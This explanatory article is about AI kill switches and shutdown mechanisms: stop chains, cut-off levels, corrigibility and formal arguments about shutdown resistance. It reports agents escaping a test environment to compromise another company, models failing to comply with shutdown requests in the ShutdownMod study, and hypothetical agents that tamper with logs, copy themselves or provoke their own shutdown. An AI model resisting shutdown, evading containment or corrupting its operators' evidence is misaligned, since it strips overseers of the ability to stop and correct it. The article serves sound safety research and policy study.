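# Kill switches and shutdown mechanisms for AI systems

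## What a shutdown mechanism has to do

A shutdown mechanism for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the set of arrangements that lets people halt the system when it misbehaves, or when it has changed so much that they no longer have grounds to trust it. Its best-known part is the kill switch. Emergency stops are much older than AI. The United States Congress required railways to fit continuous brakes in 1893, and escalators, refineries and chemical plants also have emergency stops. The idea entered AI policy as companies began to deploy systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. In July 2026, two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. That September, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, floated making such switches mandatory, as Hall reports in *What even is an AI kill switch?*

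Most of the debate concerns AI agents. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, defines an agentic AI system as one that can plan and carry out complex tasks with only limited human involvement. Where a chatbot would describe an action, an agent takes it, using direct access to tools such as file systems, web browsers and outside services. Inside the agent, a model produces text and an ordinary program acts on some of it. For example, the model writes a request to send an email, and the program, which has access to the email account, sends it. Perez concludes that because the program is conventional software, revoking its credentials or cutting its connection will halt the agent whatever the model produces. That holds as long as the operator, meaning the person or body entitled to stop the system, still controls the program and knows of every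 other place where the system runs.

People use "kill switch" in several senses. The bill in Congress covers any technical capability to throttle, suspend or shut down a system, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, also counts measures that only restrict the activity behind an incident. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), a paper on halting hostile agents from outside, is stricter and requires the switch to halt a task in progress before any harmful action completes.

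Using "kill switch" only for the cut-off, the part that halts the system once someone has decided to stop it, keeps the difficulties separate. The shutdown mechanism includes the cut-off, the monitor (the people, software or AI models that watch the system and raise an alarm), the decision to stop, and whatever keeps the system stopped. The cut-off alone can be easy. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local one is probably "technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, though he thought a global one almost impossible.

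### The steps in order

For a stop to succeed, five things have to happen in turn.

1. Someone or something notices that the system has become dangerous.
2. The operator decides to stop it, early enough for the stop to matter.
3. The cut-off works: the command gets through and deprives the system of something it needs, such as its process, credentials, network or power.
4. The system does not resist, for instance by disabling the switch or copying itself elsewhere.
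5. The system stays stopped, in a safe state: neither it nor anything that depended on it does further harm.

Perez recounts several accidents unrelated to AI that show these steps can fail separately. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, pressure alarms sounded during a release of toxic methyl mercaptan. The control-room staff attributed them to a familiar problem with condensate, and four workers died. The alarms worked, but the first step failed because nobody understood the danger. In aviation, the weak point is the second step. Pilots are supposed to break off an unstable landing approach and go around, and they have the means to do it, but they do so in only about 3% of cases.

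The last step failed at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013. An engineer parked an oil train on a slope overnight with too few hand brakes set, so the air brakes had to help hold it. A fire broke out in the locomotive, and the firefighters cut its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. With no locomotive running to supply the air brakes, their pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and forty-seven people died. Perez sees a counterpart in software, where a halted agent leaves behind tasks it has already scheduled and instructions it has sent, and a clean stop has to close each of them.

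### Emergency shutdown in industry, and what differs with AI

Process plants have the most developed version of such a chain. *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a set of university lecture notes (Lundteigen, 2026), describes a typical case. A transmitter measures the pressure in a tank and passes the reading to a logic solver, the controller that makes the safety decision. One threshold sets off an alarm. At a second, higher threshold, the logic solver sends a command to a small solenoid-operated valve, often by switching a signal off. That valve changes position and closes the main shutdown valve. Nobody has to deliberate, because the engineers made the decision when they chose the threshold. Perez describes a common arrangement in which a loss of power or signal also drives the plant towards its safe state, which means that many breakdowns of the mechanism stop the plant.

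Plants run several of these systems, one for ordinary process upsets, another for emergencies, and a third for fire and gas. Each should have its own sensors, logic and valves. Lundteigen points out that if they all shared one logic solver, its failure could disable them all at once. Engineers also assess each system as a whole, because a reliable valve gives little protection if the gauge that triggers it sticks. In *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, a handbook used in the Norwegian petroleum industry, Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009) insist on judging the total signal path, from the sensors through the control logic to the devices that act.

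Much of this applies to AI, but the trigger is harder to transfer. Pressure is a single number, and engineers can calculate how much the tank can bear. Nobody has an equivalent gauge for whether an agent has begun to pursue something other than its task. Control is also more divided. Qualified operators can shut down a plant's whole process, but Perez observes that an agent's developer, the company that deploys it and the owner of the servers can each stop only a part.

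The largest difference between stopping a train and stopping a capable AI system is that the AI system can anticipate being stopped and act on that. A train resists braking only through its momentum, while an AI agent may bypass its shutdown mechanism or corrupt the evidence its operator would use to decide whether to stop it. Perez argues that such conduct has already occurred outside the laboratory, and cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. That incident is better evidence of agents evading containment than of agents resisting shutdown, since Hugging Face did halt the intrusion.

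A shutdown mechanism for an AI agent may have to withstand attack by the agent it is meant to stop. Industrial safety systems have also faced deliberate attacks, but from people outside the process being controlled. In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, built to reprogram the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. It was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

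### The chain as a product of probabilities

The chance that a stop succeeds in a case that calls for one is the chance that every step succeeds. Write N for noticing, D for deciding in time, C for a working cut-off, R for the absence of effective resistance and S for staying stopped. Then:

P(success) = P(N) × P(D | N) × P(C | N, D) × P(R | N, D, C) × P(S | N, D, C, R)

The upright bar means "given that": P(D | N) is the chance that the operator decides in time, given that the monitor has noticed.

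Suppose, as an invented example, that the monitor detects 90% of dangerous cases. Given an alarm, the operator decides in time with probability 0.8. The cut-off then works with probability 0.95, and the system stays stopped with probability 0.95. If the system never resists, R has probability 1, and the probability that the whole mechanism works is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.65. The mechanism therefore fails in roughly one dangerous case in three, even though each part works at least 80% of the time.

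Perfecting the cut-off and every step after it would raise the total only to 0.72, because the later steps cannot recover cases that the monitor missed or the operator did not act on. Perfecting only the first two steps would raise it to about 0.90. These figures are invented, and different ones could put the bottleneck elsewhere, but the total can never be higher than the figure for the weakest step.

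The formula holds even if the steps influence one another, provided that each factor is conditional on the steps before it. The usual mistake is to use rates measured separately, on systems that did nothing to affect the result. A system that acts against its stop can lower several factors together. It can alter logs, which makes the operator less likely to notice a problem and leaves any alarm ambiguous, delaying the decision. It may also have copied itself in the meantime, so the cut-off reaches only one of two instances. If those efforts lowered the four factors in the example to 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7, the product would be about 0.12, while a drill with a passive system would still have given 0.65.

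Backup monitors help less when their errors are correlated. Two monitors that each miss one dangerous case in ten would both miss only one in a hundred if their errors were independent. If the same trick deceives both, they miss the same one in ten, and the second monitor adds nothing. Reliability engineers call this a common cause failure and guard against it by separating components. With AI, the common cause may be the system being monitored, and wiring the monitors separately does not by itself remove that cause.

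### Two ways to fail

A shutdown mechanism can fail by not stopping a system that should stop, or by stopping one that should keep running. Hauge and colleagues count the first failure as loss of safety and the second as loss of production. Perez finds both failures even in something as simple as an escalator's stop button. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them, and he died ten days later. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

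Measures that keep a system from ignoring shutdown requests tend to make it more likely to stop when it shouldn't, and vice versa. AI agents show the same tension. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) inserted a shutdown request into records of agents at work and recorded whether the model under test stopped. In one set of runs, the models could not check who had sent the request. On a collection of command-line tasks, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to comply with 4% of direct requests, but it also stopped for 26 of 32 requests planted in files and query results, where an attacker might leave them. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, stopped for none of the planted requests but failed to comply with 47.5% of the direct ones. Of seven models, only DeepSeek V4 Pro kept both rates fairly low, failing to comply with 6.7% of direct requests and stopping for 5 of the 32 planted ones.

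Thirty-two planted requests per model is a small sample, and a model that ignores an unsigned message is not clearly wrong. When the researchers gave the models a way to verify the sender's signature, Qwen's non-compliance on the same tasks fell to 11.7%, so part of its apparent resistance was probably due to being unable to verify the sender's authority. Such caution is reasonable. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

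### Two reasons to stop

Operators may want to stop a system because it has behaved aberrantly or because its agency has changed. A system behaves aberrantly when it acts outside its task or its permissions. An agent that deletes the wrong file because it misremembered the path has behaved aberrantly, even though the agent itself has not changed. A change in agency is a change in what a system pursues, how far ahead it plans or how much it can do unaided, and it need not lead to any bad act. An agent that has gained the ability to work for days without help may perform every assigned task correctly. The reason to stop it is that people tested it and granted its permissions when it was less capable.

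The two reasons for a shutdown differ in timing and evidence. Stopping a system for aberrant behaviour limits harm that has already begun, and the evidence is a specific act. Stopping it for a change in agency comes before the harm and relies on indirect signs, so the decision is easier to dispute. But waiting for an act is unsafe. Perez, following the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, notes that a more capable system may foresee which attempts to gain power people would detect, and make only the others. Fewer visible incidents could then mean better concealment. Drift falls between the two, as when an assistant moves beyond its assignment through a series of sensible steps, none of which would justify a halt on its own.

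The reason for a stop also affects what must happen before a restart. If the system was stopped over a faulty act, it may need only a repair and a narrower permission. If it was stopped because its agency changed, the earlier safety test results no longer apply, and someone has to run the tests again.

### The shutdown problem and corrigibility

Whether the fourth step holds depends on the agent itself, and philosophers and computer scientists have tried to state what a well-behaved agent would look like. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for an agent that

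- shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button,
- tries neither to prevent nor to cause the pressing of the button, and
- otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Shutting down existing game-playing programs is hardly a problem. Thornley's example is MuZero, a DeepMind system that has no model of people switching it off and no way to stop them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. An agent that understands its situation and can disable its own off-switch is different because the outcome also depends on the agent's goals, and many goals are easier to achieve by staying on. A shutdown button for such an agent must keep working, stay under human control and reliably shut the agent down. The agent must also be competent, which rules out the trivial solution of a machine that does nothing. Competence matters in practice too, because if the only agents that accept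 shutdown are useless, developers may choose useful ones that do not.

The ban on causing the button to be pressed addresses a danger described in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). An agent that gains from being shut down but cannot reach the button might deliberately do harm to make its programmers press it. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) drops the ban because he does not assume it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. He also replaces the button with any shutdown request and defines the problem relative to stated circumstances. The two positions are closer than they look, because Soares and colleagues worry about agents provoking shutdown through harm, while an agent in Thorstad's case could give an honest warning. However, Thorstad's wording permits both the warning and the provocation.

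Corrigibility is the broader ideal. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it accepts outside correction, and they set at least four conditions:

- The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault.
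- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct or stop it, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents.

Their paper separately lists five requirements for a utility function, the numerical score that an idealised agent maximises. These requirements concern only the shutdown button and are much closer to Thornley's three conditions.

The four conditions also help with steps other than the fourth. An agent that does not deceive its operators leaves intact the evidence they need to notice a problem and decide whether to stop it. One that reports a broken button helps keep the cut-off working, and one that builds only corrigible successors makes it more likely that a stopped system stays stopped. But a fully corrigible agent may still be wrong about the world or its task, and its operators would have to notice the error and ask it to stop.

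## Where a running AI system can be cut off

To stop an AI system, an operator has to cut off something the system needs, which can be done at several levels. Feldgoise and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described these levels in November 2026, from the hardware and buildings a system needs up to the software and network connections through which it acts. At each level, whoever has technical control of the cut-off may be neither the system's developer nor its owner.

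At each level, interventions can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one address or break the connections among many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the entire building. Because broader interventions tend to disrupt more, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest looking for the least disruptive intervention, or combination of interventions, that will end the incident.

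### From a single session to a data centre

Seven levels cover most cases, from the narrowest to the broadest.

| Level | Who controls it | What it stops | What it may leave running | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request or session | The model's provider, or the company whose application uses the model | The current answer or conversation | The agent's program, which can open a new session | Little beyond that user's task |
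| Agent's process | Whoever runs the machine the agent's program is on | Further actions by that program | Other programs it started, scheduled jobs, copies elsewhere | Work left half finished |
| Credentials | The owner of the account or service | Actions that need the permission | The program itself, and anything it can do without permission | Other programs or people using the same credential |
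| Network links | The local network's owner, a cloud company or an internet provider | Traffic on the blocked routes | Computation on the machine, and traffic on other routes | Other services on the same network |
| Model serving | The company that hosts the model | New output for every agent using that service | Agents' programs, and copies of the model hosted elsewhere | Every customer of the model |
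| Chip | The data centre or cloud operator | Whatever runs on that chip | The same model on other chips | Other work sharing the chip |
| Data centre | The data centre operator or its power supplier | Everything in the building | Copies in other data centres | Unrelated customers |

A broader cut-off does not always stop everything a narrower one would. Switching off the data centre that serves a model leaves the agent's program running on the customer's computer. The program can still carry out steps the model has already written, or connect to a different model.

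The most direct way to stop an agent is to end its process. Operating systems usually allow this either by sending the program a request to exit cleanly, which it can ignore, or by ending it immediately, which may leave a file half written. Neither method necessarily stops other programs that the agent has started.

The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* quotes the agency's instruction that operators should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately. Besides a way to end the process, operators may need controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and break its link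 to the infrastructure running the model.

The agent's program and the model often run on different machines, sometimes owned by different companies. Cutting the program off from its tools stops it from acting on anything outside its own machine, but the model can go on producing instructions. Cutting the program off from the model stops new instructions, though it may still carry out earlier ones. An operator who does not know how far the agent has got would have to cut both links. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the NCSC also advises organisations to keep the agent's program, its supporting infrastructure and the service running the model separate where possible. An agent that took over its own machine would then not automatically control the other two.

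An operator can cut an agent off more selectively by revoking its credentials, such as the keys and logins that prove to another system that the agent may act there. The NCSC counts credentials and sessions that are already open as part of an agent's "blast radius", the area it could damage. Open sessions matter because some services check a key only at login, so an agent may stay connected after the operator revokes the key. The NCSC wants each agent to have its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. If ten agents share one key, revoking it stops all ten, and if an agent works through an employee's account, the operator has to lock out the employee too. Turner also describes using a separate program to add the credential to each request, so that the agent cannot read or copy it.

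Perez distinguishes a hard stop, which revokes an agent's identity and authorisations, from a soft stop, which reduces its permissions or its access to tools. A soft stop suits an ambiguous alarm. An agent that can read a company's records but not change them does less damage while people investigate, though it could still leak what it reads. Both kinds of stop depend on knowing which agents exist. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises firms to list their agents, divide them into small groups and give each workload an identity whose access they can revoke.

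Network controls work best when the operator sets them before an incident. The NCSC recommends blocking connections by default and allowing only those the task requires. Its scale for network restrictions has four levels, from unrestricted access to no outside connection, with the model hosted locally. The strictest level makes it much harder for an agent to reach anyone else, but an outside provider can no longer cut off the model, so the organisation needs its own way to stop it.

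Cutting power to hardware may not stop a large AI system, because it runs on many machines. As Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) puts it, there is no single plug to pull. This is partly deliberate. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that software engineers treat any single point of failure as a serious flaw and plan for someone pulling the power supply on some of their machines. When one server stops, other software may move its work to another server or start a replacement, so a shutdown at this level has to disable that software too. Some proposals would build a switch into the chip itself, so that the chip would stop unless someone kept renewing its permission to run.

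Many systems that caused harm had no usable cut-off. Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently code some 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harm reports. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained, the analysis found no stop. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, technical capacity was usually missing in cases involving physical harm or agentic systems, while the legal authority to act was usually missing in cases of fraud, deepfakes and other informational or economic harm. These figures are a rough guide because they depend on what people reported and how the models read it.

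### Safe states and the order of a shutdown

Operators who have a cut-off must still decide how quickly to use it. The EU's AI Act requires that operators of high-risk systems be able to bring them "to a halt in a safe state", but Perez objects that the law leaves open what counts as safe. Switching off a translation tool is safe enough, but immediately stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's patient records to a new server may leave both copies incomplete.

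Perez compares four kinds of stop. On an escalator, anyone can see the hazard and press the button, and stopping is generally safe. In a process plant, an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order. On a railway, halting one train affects others, so someone has to coordinate the stop across the network. With distributed AI agents, the activity is spread across models, tools, cloud services and the companies that use them, each with different knowledge and control, and the agents may also work against the stop. Real cases can combine these features. The hospital agent resembles a process plant because its work has to end in order, and it also resembles a railway if other hospitals rely on the same records.

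Machine builders already choose between immediate and orderly stops. The international standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories:

- Category 0 removes power from the moving parts at once.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine comes to a controlled halt, and then removes it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

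For the hospital agent, the equivalent of category 1 would be to let it finish its current record and then revoke its access. If the agent were sending the records to a stranger, the operator would want category 0, because every extra second would add to the harm. An orderly stop also gives a hostile agent time to act. Separate software can limit that risk by carrying out the sequence, so that the agent does not decide when it has finished.

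### A payment agent stopped too late

An opinion article in Gulf News gives the example of an agent that sends a payment instruction to another system before anyone stops it. Suppose such an agent pays a company's suppliers. At 10:00 it accepts a forged email giving a new bank account for a supplier. It changes the supplier's record and instructs the bank to send £40,000 to that account. At 10:03 an employee notices and ends the agent's process.

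The agent has been cut off, but the payment can still go through because the bank already has the instruction. Revoking the agent's credentials at 10:03 doesn't help either, because the bank checked them at 10:00. The company can still save the money if the bank hasn't completed the payment. The false account number also remains in the supplier's record, so next month's payment would go to the wrong account even if a person made it.

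A fuller stop might go like this:

1. The company blocks the agent's connection to the bank and ends its process, so that it sends no more instructions.
2. Someone calls the bank to hold the payment or, if it has gone through, to try to recover it.
3. The company revokes the agent's credentials and cancels any payments it had scheduled.
4. Staff restore the supplier's record from a copy that the agent could not alter.
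5. They compare the bank's list of payments with the company's own before anyone restarts the agent.

The last check also prevents duplicate payments. If the process ended after the agent sent a genuine payment but before it recorded it, a restarted agent could find the invoice still open and pay it again. Gulf News recommends deciding in advance who may approve a restart, as well as who may order the stop.

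*Setting up an AI agent correctly part 2 six safeguards*, from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, describes a kill switch as a control that immediately removes an agent's access to company systems. It also covers recovery, recommending backups on disconnected drives that the agent cannot reach and citing an adviser who wants firms to be able to reverse an agent's actions. Some actions cannot be reversed, so safeguards against them have to apply before they take effect. An agent that only checks invoices does not need authority to release money. If it does need that authority, every payment to a new account can be held for an hour, which would have made the 10:03 stop successful.

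### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Perez recounts how the United States government caused a much broader stop in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. This was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with classifiers (automatic filters) that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to a limited number of organisations that defend against cyberattacks or provide infrastructure.

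On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, including its own employees, from accessing both models. The government said it acted because someone had shown a way around the safeguards, but it published no specific finding about national security. Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities and that nobody had shown any harm.

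The order did not cover American users, but Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The company had 90 minutes to take Fable down, according to the headline of an Axios report that Perez cites. The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos in late June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the demonstrated bypass.

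The withdrawal is good evidence that a developer can take a widely used model out of service at short notice. It is much weaker evidence that a developer could stop a dangerous agent, because the order concerned who could use the models and neither model was resisting. Narrow cut-offs also have to be built beforehand. If Anthropic had already verified its users' nationality, it could have left the American ones connected, although collecting that information would have reduced users' privacy.

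Every service built on a withdrawn model needs a replacement or stops working. IT Brew warns that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that rely on it, and that it may be unclear whether the software vendor or the customer's technology chief has the authority to do so. The damage depends on what the service does and what it can fall back on. A writing assistant can be unavailable for a week with little harm, but a hospital or power company would need another model ready, or staff who can do the work by hand. Perez's proposals for cases where a stop fails include fallbacks that do not rely on AI. These are just as useful when a stop succeeds, because they let operators keep the service running after shutting down the model.

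### Copies and open weights

Anthropic could withdraw its models because it controlled access to them. That control weakens once copies exist elsewhere, and how much it weakens depends on what was copied. An agent's program, with its notes and settings, may be only a few files. If the agent copies these to another machine but still calls the same provider's model, the provider can cut off both instances by closing the accounts they use. A copy of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, is much harder to shut off, because anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the provider.

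Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. They can later remove the download page but cannot recall the copies. A running copy can still be stopped by shutting down its hardware, particularly for the largest models, which need many specialised chips and often run in commercial data centres. Smaller models can run on a single machine in someone's office, and the authorities would have to find each machine and have the power to stop it.

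Attack software already uses open models. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* describes frameworks that use groups of agents to probe computer systems for weaknesses. They began as legitimate security-testing tools, but attackers have adopted them, often with open models or model access bought from illegal resellers. Infrawatch, a cybersecurity intelligence firm, tracked such frameworks on 8,105 host machines, but the count does not show how many of them carried out attacks or ran open models. A provider can cut off a reseller it identifies, but no single company can cut off the other attackers. The NCSC's eight-point response, published in November 2026, therefore tells potential victims how to protect themselves, for example by removing exposed services and limiting how many requests an account can make.

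A victim can stop an attack on its own systems without stopping the agent behind it. According to Perez, Hugging Face halted the July intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only four days later. Until then, nobody outside OpenAI could have told it which agents to shut down. Feldgoise and colleagues list the origin of an incident among the first things to establish before ordering a shutdown, along with who controls the relevant cut-off and how to contact them. The NCSC encourages organisations to make agents easier to trace by running them from network addresses that outsiders can look up and adding identifying information to their messages, though attackers have good reason not to do so.

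Vermeer, the RAND scientist who thought a global switch almost impossible, told Hall that local interventions could be enough for the incidents seen so far. He has also explored using "hunter/killer" AI agents to track down and disrupt a rogue system in worst-case scenarios. Hall calls this idea far more speculative. It would also introduce more agents that might need to be stopped.

### Stopping an agent from outside

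A website can influence a hostile agent that visits it only through what the agent reads, because the site doesn't control the agent's process or model. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* presents KILLBENCH, a benchmark that tests whether a signal placed in a web page can make an agent abandon a harmful task before completing it. The agents received 550 harmful prompts across eight scenarios, including harassment, cybercrime and the collection of personal data. The researchers tried four kinds of signal on agents built with five models, including an open model altered to remove its safety training. Some of the agents were told to ignore any such signal. The researchers also ran 250 harmless tasks to see whether the signals stopped legitimate agents.

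Such a signal can fail because the agent never encounters it or because the agent continues despite it. KILLBENCH measures only the second kind of failure. Every agent that had not already refused the task encountered the signal on the second page it visited, so the measured success rates are an upper limit on what the signals would achieve on real websites.

The main measure also leaves out agents that would have refused anyway:

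conditional halt rate = (share of runs halted on first meeting the signal) / (1 − share refused before meeting it)

In a made-up example of 100 runs, the agent refuses 40 on its own, halts in 30 as soon as it reads the signal, stops in 10 after doing part of the harmful task, and never stops in 20. The simple halt rate is 30%. But only 60 runs reach the signal, so the conditional rate is 30/60, or 50%. The 10 late stops don't count as successes because some harm has already happened.

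None of the four signals was reliable. Whether an agent halted depended strongly on its underlying model and partly on chance, and all four signals also stopped harmless agents. The dependence on the model is a serious weakness against deliberate attackers, who can pick a model that doesn't respond to the signal. It matters less when an agent goes wrong by accident, since its owner did not choose the model for its failure to respond. Stopping harmless agents does little harm to a website that doesn't accept automated visitors, but a shop that takes orders from customers' agents would lose sales.

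## Whether AI systems resist being shut down

An agent is usually more likely to achieve its goal if it keeps running. Much of the concern about shutdown resistance, meaning behaviour that prevents or delays a system's own shutdown, rests on this observation. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A coffee-fetching robot could resist shutdown without fearing death, simply because it can't finish its job while it is off.

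### The argument from instrumental convergence

Philosophers call a goal instrumental when an agent pursues it as a means to something else, as people pursue money. Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, from 2012, holds that some instrumental goals help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Self-preservation is a standard example. Thorstad sets out the resulting argument in three steps:

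1. For a wide range of final goals and situations, an agent would improve its chances of achieving its goal by preserving itself.
2. Agents with such goals are therefore likely to pursue self-preservation.
3. They are therefore likely to avoid shutdown.

He first objects that step 2 does not follow from step 1, because an agent may have several goals. A robot that fetches coffee may also care about doing what its owner wants. Staying on serves the first goal but may damage the second, and the thesis does not specify which matters more to the robot. This objection is logically correct, but an extra goal gives the robot a reason not to resist shutdown only if resisting would damage that goal. A robot that wants to fetch coffee, clean the floor and stock the fridge has three reasons to stay on. The argument therefore needs a premise about what else the agent cares about and how much, and the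 objection does not establish whether that premise is true.

Thorstad's second objection concerns step 3. He argues that the difficulty of shutdown supports the claim that AI threatens human existence only if the agent would resist shutdown in situations where its own actions would lead to catastrophe. A catastrophe would set back many goals, including any that involve human welfare, so an agent with such goals would have a reason to accept shutdown.

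This objection works well against the argument it addresses, provided the agent can foresee the catastrophe. An agent that causes harm by mistake may not foresee it. The objection is also weak in the ordinary cases a shutdown mechanism must handle. For example, losing £40,000 to a forged email would not defeat most of the goals an agent might have, so the prospect of that loss gives the agent little reason to welcome being shut down.

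### Thornley's first theorem

The informal argument does not specify which features of an agent make it resist shutdown. Thornley addresses this question with three theorems. They describe an agent as having beliefs and preferences, but the agent only has to act as if it had them.

The first theorem concerns an agent that can influence its own shutdown button. It can *leave* the button alone, try to *prevent* anyone from pressing it, which makes a press less likely, or try to *cause* someone to press it, which makes a press more likely. At the next moment, either the button is pressed and the agent shuts down immediately, or it is unpressed and the agent carries on. The agent's choice changes only the chances of those two results, so it gives up nothing by tampering with the button.

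The theorem has six conditions:

1. The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is on offer.
2. The agent thinks at least one step ahead and judges each action by what it expects to follow.
3. The agent does not care whether it tampered with the button, as long as everything else turns out the same.
4. Shifting probability between outcomes that the agent ranks equally makes no difference to it.
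5. If the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
6. The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a correspondingly lower chance of Y.

An agent that meets all six conditions will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the button unpressed, and will reliably try to get it pressed if it prefers that instead. Only an agent with no preference between the two outcomes avoids both behaviors.

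The proof requires only a ranking of outcomes, but invented numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose the agent values carrying on at 10 and shutting down at 2. If it leaves the button alone, the chance of a press is 50%. Acting to prevent a press cuts that chance to 5%, and acting to cause one raises it to 95%. The expected value of acting to prevent a press is then 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 10, or 9.6.

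| Action | Chance of a press | Carrying on worth 10, shutdown worth 2 | Carrying on worth 2, shutdown worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 5% | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| Leave | 50% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cause | 95% | 2.4 | 9.6 |

The first agent prevents shutdown and the second causes it. A much weaker preference would give the same result. If continuing were worth 6.1 and shutdown 6, preventing shutdown would still score slightly higher, because nothing in the setting heavily penalizes it.

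Thornley's second theorem implies that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will usually have a preference between a short life and a long one, provided it can rank every pair of prospects. He imagines an agent that can discover from zero to five facts in either a short life or a long one, and that always prefers more facts when the length of life is the same. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them.

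Under the third theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button later. Patience also helps make an agent useful. A fact-finding agent that would give up 50 facts today for 101 tomorrow is moderately patient, and the same preference leads it to give up the 50 facts if that keeps it running long enough to find the 101. Making tampering require a sacrifice is therefore only a partial protection, since the sacrifice has to be larger than a patient agent would accept.

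The theorems show that any agent that doesn't interfere with its shutdown button must violate at least one of their conditions. They don't show that every agent will resist shutdown, and designers can use the conditions to consider which one an agent should violate.

### What changes when someone asks

Thorstad's main reply to the first theorem uses his dog as an analogy. The dog would rather eat something foul than leave it, but he drops it when told to, so his preference depends on whether anyone has asked. Thorstad argues that Thornley's agent is like a dog that nobody has given a command, and that a request to shut down would change two things.

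One factor is what the agent believes. If people ask it to stop, perhaps urgently, it has evidence that carrying on might be disastrous. Suppose the request convinces the first agent in the table that carrying on has a 10% chance of leading to a disaster worth −100. Carrying on is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, which is less than the 2 it gets from shutting down.

All six of Thornley's conditions still hold in this case, and the agent now tries to cause its own shutdown, which is the other behaviour the theorem predicts. Thorstad does not object to that, though Thornley's definition of the problem rules it out. The result also depends on how much the agent trusts the request. With these numbers, it complies only if it puts the probability of disaster above about 7%. An agent that believes its operators are confused or the request is forged may put the probability lower. Thorstad acknowledges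 that the philosopher Sven Neth has challenged the kind of solution this reasoning relies on.

Tampering after someone has asked the agent to stop also disobeys that person, and an agent that respects human preferences would treat this as a reason not to tamper. Such an agent violates the third condition, so the theorem no longer applies.

Thornley had already considered agents that dislike tampering, but he doubts whether training could reliably produce them. Developers might penalise one way of blocking the shutdown button until the agent stops using it. They would not know whether the agent had learned to avoid all interference with shutdown or only that method. They also would not know whether the aversion would hold when an unusually large reward was at stake.

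Thorstad replies that developers would need to train this specific aversion only if the agent were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore pleas to stop. He considers failing to do everything people want much less extreme, and gives the example of his dog, which often disobeys him but would not eat him.

Most of Thorstad's reply holds up as an objection to using the theorem as evidence for existential risk. It is less reassuring about shutdown in general, because it covers only what happens after someone has asked the agent to shut down. His own version of the shutdown problem also requires that the agent not prevent such requests, and an agent that shuts down when asked may still learn to keep people from asking.

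### Behaviour in situations that training did not cover

Thorstad also examines a result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) about agents in unfamiliar situations. Training covers only some of the situations an agent will meet. Many different reward functions, or rules that score each situation, would lead to equally good behaviour in the training situations, and Krakovna and Kramar roughly assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any of them.

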